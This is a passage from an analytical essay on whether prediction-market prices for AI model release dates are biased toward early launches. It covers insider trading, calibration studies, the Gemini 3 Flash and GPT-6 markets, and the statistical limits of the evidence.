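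The people who sold those shares at 50 cents bear the loss. If they expect to trade against insiders often, they will ask for better prices or stop trading, and the market may then become less accurate in the long periods when no insider is active. Employers object because the information belongs to them. OpenAI bans employees from using it for personal gain on prediction markets. Google told Axios that such betting was "a serious breach of our policies" and that it had placed the engineer on leave (*Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, 2026). Polymarket stressed how closely it had worked with the prosecutors.

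Companies value what their employees know about deadlines. Kubinec notes that Google and Anthropic run internal prediction markets, where staff bet fake money on questions such as when a team will finish a project.

### Why the information arrives late

An employee can't trade on a launch date before the company has chosen one. The chosen date may still slip, so a bet placed two months ahead is riskier than one placed two days ahead, and it also ties up money for longer. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents 30 days before its deadline, and an insider learns five days before the deadline that the launch is on. Their purchases may lift the price to 90 cents, but the price recorded at 30 days is still 40. Inside information could therefore make prices in the final week look accurate without correcting an earlier bias.

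Someone who knows a model is late could correct prices sooner by buying No. That may have happened with Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper version of Gemini 3. On November 28, 2025, its contracts implied a 1% chance of release by November 30, 9% by December 15 and 91% by December 31. ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025) identified three accounts with large positions in the market. One had bet $14,000 on a launch in the second half of December by buying No on the first two deadlines and Yes on the third. Its only previous trade was a winning bet on another Gemini release. The second, which had never traded before, had put $17,810 into a similar position. The third held more than $50,000, although its last five bets had averaged less than $50.

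By then, market prices implied an 82% chance of a launch between December 16 and 31, so the three accounts were not alone in their view. But the first account was already up more than 40%, so it must have bought before prices became so one-sided. Google released the model on December 17. Whether or not these traders had inside information, they were betting against a deadline more than two weeks away, and trades like theirs push down the price of an early launch.

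A bet on inside information is worthwhile only if the market is large enough. The Gemini 3 Flash contract for December 17 alone drew $2 million, by Struct's count. In the spring of 2025, an OpenAI employee who knew that GPT-5 would not be ready by May could have bought No on the May 31 contract, but its lifetime volume was only $42,000.

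## Were early launches overpriced, and if so why?

The few surviving prices show no sign that traders expected AI models to launch too early. The table covers the known dated prices of by-date contracts from 2023 to 2025, excluding closing prices. It compares expected with actual Yes results, as in the invented ladder. A positive gap means traders expected launches too soon.

| Release | Deadlines and prices | Yes results expected | Yes results | Gap per contract |
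|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | May 31: 0.4 cents a week before; Aug 10: 75 cents in launch week | 0.75 | 1 | −12 points |
| Gemini 3 | Nov 22: 69 cents, reported 5 days before | 0.69 | 1 | −31 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Nov 30: 1 cent; Dec 15: 9 cents; Dec 31: 91 cents, all on Nov 28 | 1.01 | 1 | 0 points |

With each release counted once, prices were 14 points too low on average, so traders expected launches slightly too late. But this could easily be luck, because the average gap would have a standard error of about 18 points even if every price had been exactly right.

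Only three releases remain, and they aren't fully independent, since two are Gemini models that Google launched within a month of each other. The prices also date from anywhere between 2 and 33 days before the deadline. Only the 91 cents that traders paid for a Gemini 3 Flash release by December 31 comes from close to the 30-day mark.

The surviving prices may also make the market look more accurate than it was. The figures of 75 cents for GPT-5 and 69 cents for Gemini 3 come from news stories written just before the launches, and such stories are easier to find if the launch then happened. Choosing stories that quote a high price would not cause this bias by itself, because a fairly priced 75-cent contract should still win three times in four. A high price from the week of the false October leak about Gemini 3 would have been evidence that the market priced launches too early, but no such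 price survives.

### What ten missed deadlines can show

Ten of the 21 by-date contracts from 2023 to 2025 resolved No, but whether traders expected launches too early depends on the prices they paid. Thirty days before the deadline, 16 of the 21 contracts covered models that were still unreleased, though some of these contracts may not have been open yet. Six of the 16, or 37.5%, resolved Yes. By this count, traders expected launches too early only if they paid more than 37.5 cents on average for a Yes share. If they paid 25 cents, they expected launches too late.

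Giving each release equal weight raises that threshold to 43 cents. GPT-5 met three of its nine deadlines, Gemini 3 met two of five, GPT-5.2 met its only one, and Grok 5 met none.

A long run of failures is also weak evidence of overpricing because one late launch can make several contracts fail. Suppose traders thought in January 2025 that GPT-5 had a 40% chance of arriving after August 5. Then all six of its failed contracts had a 40% chance of failing together, so six losses would be no more surprising than one. Even ten unrelated contracts, each fairly priced at 10 cents, have a 35% chance of all failing.

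### Evidence from other contracts

Much larger studies have tested prediction markets in general, though none isolates AI releases. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* uses 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. It relates the true chance of an event, P, to its price, p, through the equation

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match outcomes. A negative a means that Yes is too expensive in general, which is what early bias would look like in by-date contracts. When b is above 1, prices sit too close to 50 cents, so unlikely events are overpriced and likely ones underpriced.

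The study focuses on b, which on Kalshi averages 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month before a contract closes. On Polymarket, it averages 1.45 for politics but only 1.06 for sports and cryptocurrency. This comparison by subject excludes technology launches, which fall into a residual category that makes up 42.5% of the Polymarket contracts.

Prices too close to 50 cents would not make a whole ladder's implied launch date too early. In the invented ladder, the March, April and May contracts cost 30, 50 and 80 cents. If b were 1.32 and a were 0, their true chances would be 25%, 50% and 86%. The March contract would be too expensive and the May contract too cheap, but the expected number of Yes results would stay at 1.6 and the median date would not move. Traders would be too unsure of the date, without leaning early or late. Someone who looked only at the cheap, early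 contracts would still see them resolve No more often than their prices implied.

The best support for early bias comes from *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), which covers Kalshi contracts that depend on a single company or person. Across 6,386 such markets, the average price traders paid for Yes over the first 80% of each contract's trading life was 4.5 points too high compared with the outcomes, with a standard error of 0.44. Contracts priced in the forties settled Yes 37% of the time. In markets on broad subjects such as inflation and share indices, the gap was 0.2 points. Bartlett and O'Hara also cite earlier work by Becker, who found that Yes contracts on Kalshi did worse than No contracts across the price range.

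An AI launch depends on one company's decision, so it resembles the first group more than the second. But the markets in that group are mostly about other things, such as which words executives will say on earnings calls and which songs will top Spotify's charts. The group includes 41 markets on OpenAI's governance, but the published breakdown has no category for model releases.

Data from Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, are evidence against a large early bias. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared markets in which users asked about their own future with markets on outside events, including technology releases. The outside events happened only 0.9 percentage points less often than final prices implied. If AI launches behaved like the rest of that group, any bias toward early dates would be very small.

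Studies with a few hundred contracts can't settle the question. *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a paper mostly about software that builds machine-learning models automatically, includes a test of 178 resolved Polymarket contracts. Of these, 33 had prices between 20% and 30%, and only 12% of those 33 came true. This is weak evidence of severe overpricing, because 12% is only 1.7 standard errors below the expected 25%. The gap was also the largest among the ten price bands. If all ten bands were priced correctly and varied independently, at least one would miss by that much in either direction about 60% of the time.

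Zhang and Zhao pooled the 160 contracts priced at 55% or less. The prices implied that 60 would resolve Yes, but only 50 did, a shortfall that would arise by chance about 9% of the time. In five of the ten price bands, more contracts resolved Yes than the prices implied.

Overpricing is harder to detect in AI launches because contracts on the same model win or lose together. If each release had a ladder like the invented one, and launches were overpriced by the same 4.5 points that Bartlett and O'Hara found, it would take about 270 releases for the gap to be two standard errors above zero.

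### A preference for buying Yes

People may prefer to bet that something will happen. In the single-company and single-person markets that Bartlett and O'Hara studied, traders who accepted an existing offer bought Yes in 60% of trades, but only 31% of the markets settled Yes. If traders in AI release markets have the same preference, it would raise the Yes price for every deadline in a ladder and make launches look closer than they were.

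Traders could have corrected the price by selling Yes, but few may want to take such a large risk for an average gain of a few cents. Someone who had taken the other side of every Yes purchase in these markets would have made $9.9 million before fees, an average of $661 per market with a standard deviation of more than $35,000. The worst losses all came from markets that settled Yes. Ladders also concentrate the risk, because one launch can settle several deadlines Yes. A trader who sells one Yes share on each deadline of the invented ladder collects $1.60, then has to pay out $3 if the model launches in March.

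One Polymarket contract allows a rough check on this explanation. "GPT-5 not announced in 2024" paid Yes if OpenAI did not announce the model that year, so a preference for Yes shares would have raised its price and made an announcement look less likely. If the undated purchase at 26 cents reflected the market at the time, traders' high expectations of an announcement came from their beliefs about OpenAI rather than a preference for Yes shares.

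The prices for Gemini 3 Flash don't show the preference either, since the two deadlines that failed were already cheap in late November.

### Trust in company timetables

Traders may also take stated plans too literally. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which 1,660 people asked whether they would do things such as finish a thesis draft by Friday. These events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than final prices implied. The shortfall was 2.2 points when measured against markets on outside events at the same price.

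The error appeared within the first day of trading and was largest a week before the market closed, even when the person who set the goal never traded, so goal-setters did not create it by starting the price too high. On the first day, other users pushed the prices of outside events down towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but they didn't do the same for personal goals. Goal-setters' own orders accounted for 38% of the later movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events.

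A company that announces a launch is in a similar position to a person whose goal is the subject of a Manifold market. It has set a goal in public, and its staff know best whether it is on track. But outsiders can also check how often OpenAI or xAI has kept its dates, and thousands of traders may be watching. A stranger on Manifold can look up a person's earlier goals too, but has less reason to do so for a small play-money bet.

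Even where people are too trusting, betting against every promise may gain little. When Chen and colleagues used earlier markets to correct later prices, the forecasts improved by only 1.5%. The main problem was that prices didn't separate people who would succeed from those who would fail. For AI launches, the equivalent would be giving the same odds to Altman's promise of GPT-4.5, which he kept, and Musk's promise of Grok 3.5, which he didn't.

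### Thin trading

Few people trade a contract whose deadline is far off, so a wrong price can last. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Manifold in which researchers placed trades at random. Prices still showed the effect weeks later, most of all where few people were trading. One enthusiast could have kept the price of a contract like the May 31 one on GPT-5 too high.

In a thinly traded market, a single trader could have kept the price of an early launch too high or too low. Thin trading makes prices less reliable without pushing them in a particular direction, so it could have caused early launches to be overpriced only in combination with something else, such as a preference for buying Yes.

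More trading doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. Bartlett and O'Hara measured how much more often than chance traders lost when they accepted offers. In markets on single companies and people, the figure was close to zero through 2023 and most of 2024, then grew to between 10 and 18 points by early 2026, while Kalshi's trading volume rose sharply. Bartlett and O'Hara don't claim that the extra volume caused the change, but if thin trading were the main problem, the bias should have shrunk as volume grew.

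### The cost of locking up money

A No share bought at 97 cents six months before settlement earns about 3% if it wins. A trader who could make 10% a year elsewhere would pay only about 95 cents for that share if it were certain to win, so Yes could still trade at nearly 5 cents on a launch that had no chance of happening.

This effect shrinks quickly as the deadline approaches. With 30 days left, the same trader would pay 99.2 cents for the No share, so the effect could account for less than one cent of overpricing. The cost of waiting might explain why Yes shares look overpriced for some distant deadlines, but it can't explain a bias of several points in the last month.

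The cost of tying up money affects both sides of a market. Someone who buys Yes at 90 cents ties up nine times as much money as someone who buys No at 10. The cost should therefore raise the price of unlikely launches and lower the price of likely ones, much like the pattern in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*.

Manifold's play-money markets offer a way to test whether lost interest raised the price of Yes on Polymarket, because a Manifold user who waits for a bet to settle gives up no interest on real dollars. They still can't use that play money on another question in the meantime, which gives them some reason not to wait. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) had almost the same condition as Polymarket's contract. Its creator clarified on July 11 that the product had to be publicly available, not just announced. Both markets resolved No. If lost interest had raised Polymarket's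 price, Manifold's price should have been lower on the same day.

The outcomes of the Polymarket and Manifold contracts can't show whether an early launch was overpriced, and no dated prices are known for either contract. Manifold timestamps every order and makes the records public, so someone could reconstruct its contract's prices, as Chen and colleagues did for thousands of other markets. A difference between the two contracts' prices would still be hard to interpret, because the two groups of traders had very different reasons to get the answer right. Polymarket's contract drew about $2 million, while the most successful trader on Manifold won 191 units of play money.

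### The 2026 markets

OpenAI's two major 2026 launches with known market prices both met their deadlines. The 64 and 89 cents that traders paid for GPT-5.5 a week ahead were therefore somewhat low in hindsight.

GPT-6 is a better test because its prices were recorded much further in advance. The contract on a release by September 30 stood at 77% in late July and 72% in mid-August. Under the constant-rate assumption, a 77% chance with two months left should fall to about 67% by mid-August if nothing happens. The smaller drop suggests that traders had become slightly more confident, and GPT-6 was released by the deadline.

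OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported on September 3 that paying ChatGPT users would get the model over the coming week. At first, only enterprise customers on OpenAI's cybersecurity platform could use it, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that OpenAI began opening it a day later to business customers and to subscribers on its $100 and $200 monthly plans. The first day's access looks too narrow to count as a public release under the wording of the GPT-5 contracts, while the wider access on the second day resembles the GPT-4.5 launch, which traders accepted as public. Both days fall before the September 30 deadline, so the difference doesn't matter for that deadline.

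When GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 are added to the three earlier releases, the prices are 19 points too low on average, with a standard error of about 16. This doesn't support the claim that traders expect launches too early, though it still isn't clear evidence that they expect them too late.

The average leaves out Grok 5, which missed deadlines at the end of 2025 and on June 30, 2026. No price is known from a week or a month before either deadline. Adding Grok 5 as a sixth release would bring the average gap to zero only if traders had paid about 95 cents for the failed contracts.
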